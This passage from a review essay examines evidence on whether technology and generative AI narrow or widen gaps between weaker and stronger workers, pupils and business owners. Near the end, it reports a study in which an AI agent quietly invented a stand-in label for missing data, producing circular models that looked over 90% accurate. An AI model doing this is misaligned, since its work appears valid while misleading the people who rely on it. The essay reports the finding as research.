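| Linden, Gujarat, during school | Practice program instead of lessons | Ordinary lessons | −0.57 SD | Harmful, as for other pupils |
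| Linden, Gujarat, after school | Ordinary lessons plus practice program | Ordinary lessons | +0.28 SD | +0.4 to 0.69 SD for the weakest and oldest |
| Banerjee and colleagues, Vadodara | Maths games from earlier grades | No games | +0.37 SD | Slightly above average |
| Muralidharan and colleagues, Delhi | Mindspark centre after school | No free place | +0.37 SD | About the same as for others |
| De Barros and Ganimian, Rajasthan | Mindspark at the pupil's own level | Mindspark at grade level | +0.05 SD, not significant | +0.22 SD |

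A wider review by Muralidharan and colleagues found that programmes that only handed out computers did not improve learning. Software that let pupils review grade-level work at their own pace typically raised scores by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and the largest gains came from software that also adjusted to the pupil. These comparisons are only suggestive because they are between different studies in different countries. The Rajasthan trial, however, varied only whether the software adjusted to the pupil, and it found a benefit only for weak pupils.

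### Phones and fish

School software largely determines what a pupil should do next, whereas mobile phone owners decide for themselves how to use their phones. What owners can do with a phone depends on what else they have.

The best-known study of this is *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007), on sardine fishing in northern Kerala, in south India. Fish spoil within a day, and boats at sea could not find out prices on shore, so nearly everyone sold at their home beach. On the morning of 14 January 1997, 11 boats at one beach found no buyers and dumped their catch in the sea, while 27 buyers at two beaches within 15 kilometres were about to go home without fish.

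Mobile phone service reached three stretches of this coast in turn, in 1997, 1998 and 2000. This was a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control give a tool to some people before others. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units every week from 1996 to 2001, ten large and ten small at each of 15 beaches. Wherever phones arrived, boats began to sell at other beaches, and prices along that stretch soon became similar. Before phones, 5% to 8% of boats could not sell their catch on an average day, and afterwards almost all could. Average profits rose by 133 rupees a day, or about 9%, and shoppers paid about 4% less for sardines.

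The owners of large boats bought phones first. A handset could cost $100, and they had the most to gain from one. In Jensen's data, the average boat carried 381 kilograms of fish on that January morning, and sailing 15 kilometres to another beach cost about 205 rupees in fuel. If the price there was one rupee a kilogram higher, the trip earned an extra 381 rupees, or 176 after fuel. A boat with 100 kilograms and the same fuel bill would lose 105 rupees, and would need a price difference of more than two rupees a kilogram for the information to be worth anything. The same phone call is worth more to the person with more fish, as expected under the amplification thesis.

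Boats that used phones gained 184 rupees a day, compared with 97 for those that did not, so the gap in rupees widened. The percentage gap may have widened or narrowed, because phone users were already earning more. It narrowed only if they had been earning over 1.9 times as much as non-users.

The 97-rupee gain is more surprising because it went to people without phones. When the local catch was large, boats with phones went elsewhere to sell, which left more buyers on the home beach for everyone else. Toyama's theory is about what a tool does for its user, so it doesn't account for this kind of gain. In Kerala, that gain was more than half as large as the users' own.

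For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) returned to the area for three months in 2012 and conducted 80 interviews. By then a phone cost as little as 700 rupees and every boat carried at least one. Because access had become equal or nearly equal, the study is a useful check on Toyama's claim that equal access does not lead to equal results.

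At Chaliyam beach, the largest boats worked in units with a crew of 45 to 50 and carrier boats that could each hold four to six tons. Their owners phoned around for prices as soon as they came within range. They could act on those prices because they had borrowed from investors at several beaches, who also worked as auctioneers there. The owners of smaller boats, with a crew of four or five and a catch of about 400 to 500 kilograms, had usually borrowed from one investor. They mostly sold at their home beach, where they knew people, and then went home to sleep. One had sold elsewhere only five or six times in the past year, each time because he happened to be fishing near another beach.

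Phones were now nearly universal, but price information was still mainly useful to people with a large catch and contacts along the coast. The small operators still valued their phones for coordinating work and getting help in an emergency at sea, benefits that a study measuring only prices would miss.

Srinivasan and Burrell also disagree with Jensen's report that fishermen were free to sell to anyone. They found some who could sell only to their creditors, and buyers who colluded to keep prices down. They argue that where fishers could choose their buyers, this was partly because cooperatives and unions had spent decades providing loans and honest auctioneers, so that fishers did not depend on a single moneylender. They did not set out to disprove Jensen's main result and found no reason to reject it. Their interviews took place more than ten years after his survey ended, so some of the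 differences may reflect change over time.

How the gains were shared within a boat is less clear. Souter, in *Whatever happened to the price of fish?*, finds Jensen's analysis convincing but asks whether owners benefit more than people who rent a boat, and whether some villages benefit at the expense of others. In the large units at Chaliyam, 60% of a trip's earnings after expenses went to labour and 40% to those who put up the capital. A deckhand would therefore gain something from a better price, but he would split the labour share with dozens of others.

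M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, reached people who started with much less. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that access to the service had lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of Kenyan households. They compared areas where the number of M-PESA agents grew at different rates. The effects were larger for households headed by women. Many of these households had no good way to save or to receive money from a relative in a crisis until M-PESA gave them one, while people with bank accounts could already do most of this.

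Toyama may be right that M-PESA amplified the custom of sending money home, since a money transfer is no use to someone nobody will send money to. But if existing capacity decided who gained most, people with more money to move should have benefited most, whereas Suri and Jack found the largest benefits among other groups.

### Fast internet at work

The clearest case of technology helping skilled workers and hurting unskilled ones comes from a rich country, Norway. A public programme there lacked the money to bring broadband everywhere at once, so Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, could compare firms and workers in places that got it earlier and later. Broadband improved the productivity and labour-market outcomes of skilled workers and worsened those of unskilled workers. The likely reason is that it helped skilled workers with non-routine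 abstract work but replaced unskilled workers in routine tasks. Akerman and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation suggestive.

If that explanation is right, the unskilled workers lost out because their employers used broadband to do without them, not because they were bad at using it themselves. The school trials have no equivalent, because schools don't dismiss pupils when software can do their work. At work, a tool that does a task equally well for anyone closes the gap in performance on that task, and for the same reason may lower the pay of people who made their living doing it. Such a tool can therefore make output more equal while making incomes less equal.

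In Africa, by contrast, Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen (2019) found that fast internet raised employment, including among less educated workers. They studied 12 countries as undersea cables reached the coast, comparing places connected to the land network with places that were not. They found little sign that jobs had simply moved from elsewhere. Skilled occupations accounted for much of the overall increase. In the countries with data on firms, more businesses opened, and firms became more productive and exported more.

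These findings are compatible with the Norwegian ones, because fast internet can help a less educated worker get a job even if it helps a graduate get a better one. But unskilled workers were worse off in Norway and better off in these African countries, so the technology alone cannot explain the difference. One plausible reason is that Norwegian firms already employed people in routine office work that broadband could replace, whereas in much of Africa fast internet mainly led firms to start up or expand. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

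### Where the theory fails

Toyama's claim that technology amplifies users' existing capacity is wrong as a general rule about who gains. In Gujarat, the weakest pupils gained most from practice after school. In Delhi, weak and strong pupils gained about equally, and in Rajasthan only the weak ones benefited when the software adjusted to their level. If a tool simply multiplied what its user already has, the strongest pupils would have gained most in all three places.

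Weak users do well when the tool supplies something they lack and stronger users already have, such as a second explanation of last year's maths or a safe way to store money. It also helps a lot if they do not need to know what they are missing. A pupil who is three grades behind cannot easily say which earlier topic is causing the trouble. A laptop with 200 books on it leaves the pupil and the teacher to work that out, but Mindspark does not. Mindspark is roughly the kind of design that Archon Fung wanted engineers to pursue, although it was not made only for the poor. Its online and school versions cost more than low-income families can afford, and donors paid for the Delhi centres. A program can narrow the gaps among pupils who use it and still widen the gap between them and pupils who cannot get it.

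Stronger users benefit more when a tool is useful only with something they have more of. Knowing the price of fish at another beach is of little use without a large catch, fuel and someone trustworthy there, and cheaper phones provided none of these. Stronger workers also do better when an employer can use the tool to replace weaker ones.

Toyama has a reply to the school trials, because his definition of capacity includes organisation. The successful programmes had capable organisations behind them, so perhaps the software amplified the capacity of the charity in Vadodara or the company in Delhi, rather than that of the pupils. Results elsewhere give this some support. In Peru, the government delivered the laptops and little changed in the classroom. In Rajasthan, even schools with electricity, a computer room and a member of staff to run it got only a few hours of use per pupil in nine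 months, partly because of timetables and the time it took to walk a class to the lab.

But the reply turns the theory into a claim about which programmes will succeed, rather than which of their users will gain more. It also fits poorly with the result at Gyan Shala, a capable organisation where replacing a lesson with an hour of software set every kind of pupil back.

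## Where AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers

In the Indian school trials, weak pupils did well when software supplied something they lacked. Several large studies of customer support, office writing and programming found that language models had a similar effect on workers. The weaker workers usually gained most, while the best gained little and sometimes did slightly worse. It is less clear how much language models narrow the gap in whole jobs than in short, well-defined tasks.

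### A tool that learned from the best agents

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), covers a large American software company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant. The data include 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

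The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. During each chat it suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats labelled by outcome, giving extra weight to top performers' chats.

The company introduced the assistant gradually because only two trainers ran the introductory sessions and the budget covered a limited number of users. Managers also avoided sending a whole team for training together, so agents who did the same job started at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how agents' output changed when they got the assistant with how it changed over the same period among agents who did not yet have it.

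Managers chose which agents got the tool first, and the agents they chose were already better than average. Agents who eventually got it had resolved 2.0 issues an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never did. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents with their own earlier records and allowed for experience, the estimated gain fell from 24% to 15%. A pilot that gave the tool to a random half of about 50 agents produced similar results, although data on its control group were missing, so the researchers used other agents for comparison.

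Gains varied widely around the 15% average, depending on agents' skill and experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction over three months. The bottom fifth went on to resolve 36% more issues an hour with the tool, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, and those with over a year in the job did not gain. The gain across less skilled and less experienced agents was about 30%. New agents who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a rate that took agents without it eight to ten months to reach.

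The best agents' resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. They followed the AI's suggestions about as often as weaker agents did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the best agents sometimes accepted a ready-made reply instead of writing a better one.

Some of the levelling could be regression to the mean, but averaging over three months reduces that risk. Output among the top third also kept rising after the tool arrived, whereas regression to the mean alone would have lowered it.

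There is some direct evidence that the tool passed on the practices of top agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar the messages of strong and weak agents were, on a scale where 1 means the same in meaning. The score stayed at 0.55 among agents without the tool and rose to 0.61 among those with it. This rise is larger than it looks, because even a strong agent's own messages from before and after the tool arrived scored only 0.67. Weaker agents' messages also changed more than top agents' did. This evidence is only suggestive, because messages also change when customers ask about different things.

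### A randomised trial at Alibaba

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a larger and cleaner test at Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. The agents dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries in chats of about eight minutes, often several at once. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it.

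On average, access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days, probably because the company's rules on what agents could offer had not changed.

Ni and colleagues sorted the agents into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. The weakest fifth used the assistant's suggestions in 39.3% of chats, and the strongest fifth in 18.3%. Access to the assistant raised the weakest agents' ratings by an estimated 0.81 points and lowered the strongest agents' by 0.28. The strongest agents' customers also became slightly more likely to return with the same problem. When these agents used the assistant, they spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly,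 which may explain their lower ratings.

The strongest agents used the assistant less than the weakest agents did. They used it in 19.7% of chats where its diagnosis matched the problem the agent finally recorded and in 15.5% where it did not, compared with 40.4% and 37.0% for the weakest agents. Both groups used it only slightly less when the diagnosis was wrong, so the strongest agents' lower use was not due to being better at spotting its mistakes.

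The estimated effect of the assistant on the weakest agents' ratings may be too large because it includes some regression to the mean. Agents received only about 33 ratings each in four weeks, so some must have landed in the bottom fifth by chance and would have recovered without help. Yet the estimated effect is about as big as the group's whole rise, from an average rating of 2.18 to 2.98 with the assistant.

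Chat length is a safer measure, because Ni and colleagues did not use it to sort the agents. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 5.7% for the weakest fifth of agents and made no detectable difference for the top two fifths. By that measure, the assistant narrowed the gap between agents, but by much less than the ratings suggest.

### Writing and solving a business problem

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* covered a wider range of occupations. In early 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, for two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each, such as a press release or a delicate email. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

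ChatGPT cut the average time spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Among people without ChatGPT, the correlation between grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41, because good writers tended to do well both times. Among people with access, it was only 0.14. Those with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while those with high grades stayed about where they were. Both groups saved around ten minutes, so ChatGPT narrowed the gap in quality but not in speed.

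Everyone in that experiment had been to college. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* compared people with more and less schooling in an experiment on 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. The less educated group had finished high school but had completed less than half of any further course. Participants read an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a business such as a café, studied a short report with a chart and a table, and wrote a reply that explained the cause and proposed a solution. Randomly chosen participants could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report loaded.

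| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI (standard deviations) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the cause with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
| Minutes taken without AI | 10.7 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| Minutes taken with AI | 9.7 | 8.9 | 0.8 |

Scores are measured from the average of the less educated group without AI, so that group's average is zero. The assistant closed about three quarters of the gap in scores between more and less educated participants, and less educated people with it scored far higher than more educated people without it. The remaining gap was not statistically significant. More educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions and organised their conversations with it better, which may explain why they still had a lead.

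### Why weaker workers gain more

These studies also fit the explanation given for the Indian schools, that the tool fills a gap in what weaker users know. A new support agent may not know which questions to ask about a failed payroll run. The best agents already know, and the assistant learned from them, so it could add little to their knowledge.

The support study has other evidence for this besides the comparison of strong and weak agents. Among problems that were equally common across the company, the assistant shortened chats by 15% for those least familiar to the agent and by 10% for the most familiar. It also made agents' English more like that of a native speaker of American English, more so in the Philippines than in the United States.

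The tool's output also has to be reliable, because weaker workers are less able to check it. In the advice model described earlier, the poor judge gains more than the good judge only if most of the advice is good and the good judge already knows much of it. The support assistant helped keep its advice good by making no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic, so novices avoided some of the hardest decisions about whether to trust it. It saved the most time, 14%, on moderately rare problems. It saved about 10% on the most common problems, which agents could already handle, and 11% on the rarest, for which it had less data. A tool that keeps offering answers beyond its abilities can do harm, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues found with consultants who used GPT-4.

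Levelling also depends on the tool being no better than the strongest workers, as in Benzell and Myers's model. GPT-3 probably met this condition in customer support. The studies described so far used models released between 2020 and 2025, so their results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. The Argentine study also notes that more capable AI could weaken or reverse the levelling it found.

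### Ceilings, pasting and short tasks

Some of the narrowing may have occurred because strong workers had little room to raise their scores. In the writing experiment, people with high first grades were already near the top of a seven-point scale. In Argentina, only 13% of less educated people with the assistant and 21% of more educated people scored 9.75 or more out of 10, so a ceiling may have hidden some of the more educated group's gains but is unlikely to account for most of the narrowing. In the support study, the best agents did not gain even though issues resolved per hour had no maximum.

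Another possibility is that participants handed in the AI's answer, which is close to what happened in the writing experiment. A third of people with access to ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but most of them spent no more than two minutes on it. ChatGPT users also got no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output did. The gap between writers shrank largely because ChatGPT had written most of the answers, substituting for the writers' skill rather than amplifying it. In Argentina, 64% of those who used the assistant pasted in a full AI-written text, and less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to do so.

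del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of this research, call the habit "passive pasting" and see it as a sign of automation rather than learning. It does not make the levelling unreal, since an employer who needs a press release gets a good one either way. But it does mean that the weaker writer has added little, and the employer could have asked the program directly.

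Pasting the AI's output explains much less of the results in the support study. Agents followed only 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average, and even the 20% of agents who followed the fewest became 10% more productive. To measure what people add, an experiment also needs to record how well the AI does alone. Bennett (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered such a trial with programmers in India, in which the same models will also attempt every task without human help.

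The strongest reason for caution is that more than 70% of the experiments reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used simple tasks, where novices tended to gain most. The evidence was mixed for complex tasks, which they define as those that score high on at least three of four measures: how much knowledge the task requires, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much context it needs.

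Noy and Zhang say much the same about their experiment. Each task could be fully described in a short prompt and required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, they asked participants about their real jobs. About a third of those not using ChatGPT said it was no use to them, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

### Programmers at work

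Programming is a good test of whether the results hold in longer and more complicated work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The trials, run in 2022 and 2023, tested GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested completions for the code a programmer was typing.

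Programmers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week, but the plausible range is wide, from about 6% to 46%. Output varied greatly from week to week, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those offered the tool signed up in the first two weeks. Less experienced programmers were more likely to adopt Copilot and seemed to gain more from it. Cui and colleagues call that difference suggestive, and only Microsoft supplied data on seniority and time in the job.

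Across a wider set of studies, the gains from AI varied widely with the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025 and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, whose code is public. The company and open-source figures were not statistically significant.

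These figures rest on only three company studies and four open-source ones, so they do not show that AI was useless outside the laboratory. The studies also measured different things, with nine timing tasks and the rest counting changes or lines of code. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference between students and experienced programmers, though they had too few studies to rule one out. Still, a tool that barely changes anyone's output cannot close much of a gap, so laboratory results probably overstate how much AI narrows the gap between programmers in real jobs.

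In METR's first trial, AI slowed down experienced programmers, who were working on code they knew well and so had less to gain from it. METR's later estimates, though uncertain, point to a speed-up instead. If experts now benefit from AI even on familiar code, it may narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers less than earlier AI tools did.

Even a large gain in coding speed may do little for the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that human bottlenecks elsewhere in the work held back much of the benefit. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of apps did not rise. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and at 0, extra AI work would add nothing without more human work.

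The earlier example of a job with two tasks assumed an elasticity of 1. A tool that did one of the tasks at a level of 40 doubled the output of a worker with a skill of 10 at both, from 10 to 20. With an elasticity of 0.25 and the tasks still equally important, the same tool raises that worker's output only to about 12.5. The gap with a colleague whose skill is 40 at both tasks falls from 30 to about 27.5, rather than to 20. A junior programmer with an excellent coding tool may therefore remain well behind a senior colleague who is better at deciding what to build and checking that it works.

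### Pay and hiring

More equal output doesn't necessarily lead to more equal pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no wage data, but they calculated that the support company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours. The company might respond by hiring more novices, since they become useful sooner, or by employing fewer people overall.

Evidence on hiring is mixed. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI cut hiring of junior employees aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while the effects in Denmark were below 1%. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, Leigh (2026) cites other research suggesting that the American slowdown may be mostly due to working from home, which makes new staff harder to train. He also warns that even if AI narrows wage gaps, total income inequality could grow as more income goes to owners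 of capital.

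## Where AI widens the gap

In the studies where AI helped weaker workers the most, participants usually worked on a task that someone else had defined, such as answering a customer or writing a press release. AI seems more likely to widen the gap when people must decide what to ask, which answers to act on and whether the result is right. The evidence for this is thinner, and the strongest is a randomised trial of business advice in Kenya.

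### A business adviser on WhatsApp

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The typical owner was 26 years old and had run the business for about a year, and just over half had finished college. The owners sold fast food, raised chickens, or ran shops offering internet access and printing. The researchers randomly assigned 322 of them to receive an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to free business training guides, which almost nobody seems to have used.

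The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The researchers instructed it to answer each question with three to five practical steps suited to a Kenyan business with little money. Owners could type a number to get more detail on a step. The researchers warned owners that some of the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which advice to follow.

Owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before they got the adviser and four in the two months afterwards. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But businesses that had started in the bottom half did nearly 10% worse with it than similar businesses without it, while those in the top half may have done over 15% better. If a weak and a strong business would have earned 10 and 40 without the adviser, they would earn about 9 and 46 with it. The gap would grow from 30 to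 37, and the strong business would earn about five times as much as the weak one instead of four. This is amplification in both points and percentages, and it goes further than Toyama's theory requires, because the weak businesses did worse with the adviser instead of gaining only a little.

The loss among weak businesses is more certain than the gain among strong ones. If the adviser had no effect, a loss as large as the weak businesses' would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and a gain as large as the strong businesses' about 7% of the time. The results were also weaker when Otis and colleagues analysed proportional changes instead of changes in shillings. They argue that the proportional method is unreliable here because it gives too much weight to businesses that reported earning nothing.

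### Similar advice, different choices

In their 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues found little sign that owners of stronger businesses asked better questions. The median owner sent nine messages in the weaker group and eight in the stronger group, and received 15 pieces of advice in both. The researchers also trained a program to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and it did no better with the adviser's answers. The sample was small enough that the program could have missed a modest difference.

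The difference lay in the changes owners made to their businesses. When surveyed about these changes, weak owners with the adviser were 12 percentage points more likely than weak owners without it to mention discounts or advertising. Strong owners with the adviser showed no such increase, but they were about 10 points more likely than other strong owners to mention the AI itself, and they described their changes in more specific terms. One found another way to get power during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café.

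Two of the conversations show how differently owners could treat similar suggestions. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after the supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser's suggestions included flexible pricing. Asked for more detail, it proposed bulk discounts, a loyalty programme and occasional "buy one get one free" offers. The last was an odd idea for a business whose costs had just gone up. The seller later asked what else to sell and chose other dairy products from the adviser's list. After failing to find a reliable supplier and getting a poor response from customers, the seller reported that yoghurt had not worked, and the adviser gave another list.

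The owner of a fast-food stall, from the stronger half, also got a list that included a loyalty programme, but challenged it, pointing out that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that higher prices might scare off customers with low or middle incomes. The owner then asked how many customers a new menu might win or lose, discussed the options with staff and tried one special meal before considering a complete change. When the adviser recommended collecting feedback, the owner replied that many customers were bus passengers passing through, whose opinions might be a poor guide.

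In the advice model described earlier, this is the difference between a poor judge and a good one. But two conversations selected by the researchers cannot establish why a whole group gained or lost. The evidence on discounts is also less clear than it seems, because even without the adviser, 55% of strong owners mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of weak owners. The adviser raised the weak owners' rate to about the level of strong owners without it. Discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business, but they may pay off only for owners who have enough stock and customers to make up for the lower price.

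That suggests another explanation, that strong owners had more of what they needed to carry out good advice. Renting out gaming accessories requires a café that gamers visit and probably some money to buy the accessories. Toyama would count these resources as capacity, along with judgement. Otis and colleagues attribute their result to differences in both how owners chose advice and how they carried it out, and do not know whether teaching weak owners to choose better would remove the harm.

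The trial found no sign, within the limits of its size, that familiarity with chatbots explained the gap. About 36% of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, but the adviser's effect did not differ detectably between them and the others. Being used to chatbots was apparently not enough to tell which advice suited the business.

### Programmers who choose their own work

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), a much larger but less conclusive study, provides evidence that AI widens the gap between programmers. The researchers examined the work of 160,097 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share software. They trained a program to recognise whether a function (a small, self-contained block of code) was written by AI. Given one function by a person and one by an AI, the program correctly identifies the AI-written one 96% of the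 time.

By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of the Python functions that American programmers contributed. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their code and the most experienced users for 27%. Daniotti and colleagues compared each American programmer's output across quarters as their AI use changed. Going from no AI to the 29% average was associated with 3.6% more commits, the batches of changes that programmers submit to a project. The increase was 6.2% for senior programmers, while early-career programmers showed no significant increase. Senior programmers were also the ones who used AI to combine software libraries they had not combined before.

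How much people use AI is a poor guide to how much they benefit. At Alibaba, the weakest support agents used an AI assistant most and gained most. On GitHub, beginning programmers also used AI most but gained little from it. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior programmers understand AI-written code faster and are better at spotting mistakes in it.

This conflicts with the company trials of GitHub Copilot, where less experienced programmers seemed to gain more. The difference may be partly because those trials randomly assigned access to the tool, whereas people on GitHub chose when to use it. Comparing programmers with themselves over time removes fixed differences in talent, but not changes in what they are working on. A senior programmer who starts an ambitious project may use more AI and submit more code that quarter, but would have submitted more code even without AI.

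The work differed too. At a company, a manager or senior colleague often chooses the task and someone else reviews the code, so a junior programmer has less to decide about what to build and whether it works. Contributors to public projects make more of those decisions themselves. Copilot's completions also required less judgment than a whole function does.

Neither result is strong enough to refute the other. The company trials found only suggestive evidence of an advantage for juniors, and commit counts don't measure code quality. Errors in recognising AI-written code also make the estimated gains on GitHub too small. If these errors were more common in beginners' code, they could hide a benefit to beginners.

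### One tool, two tasks

An experiment with management consultants shows more clearly how much depends on the task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of GPT-4, from 2023, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked on a creative assignment about developing and launching a product, which GPT-4 could do well. According to a summary by Business Data Solutions (2026), those with AI completed 12.2% more of the assignment's parts, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The gap between weaker and stronger consultants also shrank.

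Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to combine spreadsheet figures with details from interviews to solve it. Without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. One of those two groups had also received a short introduction to writing prompts.

Most of these consultants could have solved the case unaided, so GPT-4 led some of them away from the right answer. The averages do not show whether it misled the weaker consultants more than the stronger ones. Because the researchers built the case to defeat GPT-4, the result is little evidence of how often such cases come up in ordinary consulting, or of how a model from late 2026 would do on the same one. It does show that workers can't always tell whether a task is beyond the AI's abilities. A weak consultant who learned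 on the first assignment to trust the AI would have been badly prepared for the second.

### Skill at using AI

If people have to judge what AI tells them, their skill at judging it might matter more than their grades or knowledge of the subject. Anand and Idan (2026) tested this in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* with 179 students, mostly engineers, at Texas A&M University. The students had three days to teach themselves how large language models work, studying for at least three hours a day. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the rest could use textbooks, videos, each other and anything else except a language model.

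Students with ChatGPT averaged 56% on the final exam, compared with 48% for those without it. Skill at asking a model clear questions, checking its answers and refining the request predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, but grades and performance on an earlier test did not. Anand and Idan call this skill AI interaction competence. Beginners gained more from ChatGPT than advanced students did, but only if they had a lot of it.

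On this evidence, AI amplified a capacity that universities don't grade. A study that sorts people only by marks or past output could miss a growing gap between those who use AI well and those who don't.

The finding is provisional for several reasons. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, which may have distorted the comparison. The paper also describes its measure of competence inconsistently, in one place as a rating students gave themselves before the study and in another as something the researchers inferred from behaviour. A self-rating might capture confidence or enthusiasm instead of skill. The choice of subject adds to the problem, because students who knew how to get good answers from a chatbot may also have had a head start in learning how chatbots work.

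The claim that prior knowledge made no difference is also weak. Among students without ChatGPT, those who knew least at the start improved most, as one would expect, since they had the most to learn. Students with ChatGPT improved more evenly, and those who knew very little did not clearly gain more than they would have with ordinary materials. ChatGPT may therefore have favoured students who already knew something about the subject, but the study was too small to confirm this. Anand and Idan suggest that a complete beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an explanation is incomplete.

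In another part of the experiment, some beginners with ChatGPT also received a one-off roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. They scored 45% on average, against 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone, and their scores varied less. The roadmap helped beginners with low AI interaction competence most. An extra hour of study each day made no difference. The gain from the roadmap was significant only at the 10% level, but it fits the results from Indian schools, where weak pupils did well with software that chose their next exercise.

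### Handing the work to an agent

An agent carries out many steps of a task by itself, so its user has less to do and more to check. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an agent. Some were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on how the participants rated their own experience and confidence in data science.

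Each person had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task the company had used in hiring. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had actually left. The agent usually invented a substitute. For instance, it might label people as likely to leave if they worked long hours and had few meetings with their manager, then use those same facts to predict the label. Such a model appears to be over 90% accurate, but it only reproduces the rule the agent made up.

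Novices tended to paste in the instructions and let the agent do the work. One designer sent only two prompts, the second asking the agent whether it had met all the requirements. The designer's analysis covered everything the task required, but the designer could not explain how the model worked and did not realise what was missing from the data. Experts more often broke the problem into parts, explored the data first and questioned the agent's choices. One data scientist understood the work completely but finished only an eighth of it before time ran out.

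| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Finished a working analysis with example results | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Average score for validity | 50% | 59% |
| Average score for understanding their own analysis | 22% | 51% |
| Had the circular flaw in their model and missed it | 7 of 9 | 4 of 6 |

The last row leaves out five people who did not get as far as building a model. The experts did better on every measure except finishing, but most of the differences are based on only a few people, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Three of the eight experts still scored zero for understanding, and one of those three had handed all the work to a team of agents and run out of time to look at the result.

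Everyone in this study used AI, so the study cannot show whether the agent widened the gap between experts and novices. It does show why the answer may depend on how the work is judged. A manager who checks only whether the analysis is complete would conclude that novices had overtaken the experts, while one who checks whether it is valid would still slightly prefer the experts' work. People who trusted AI more were more confident in what they produced, but their work was no better.

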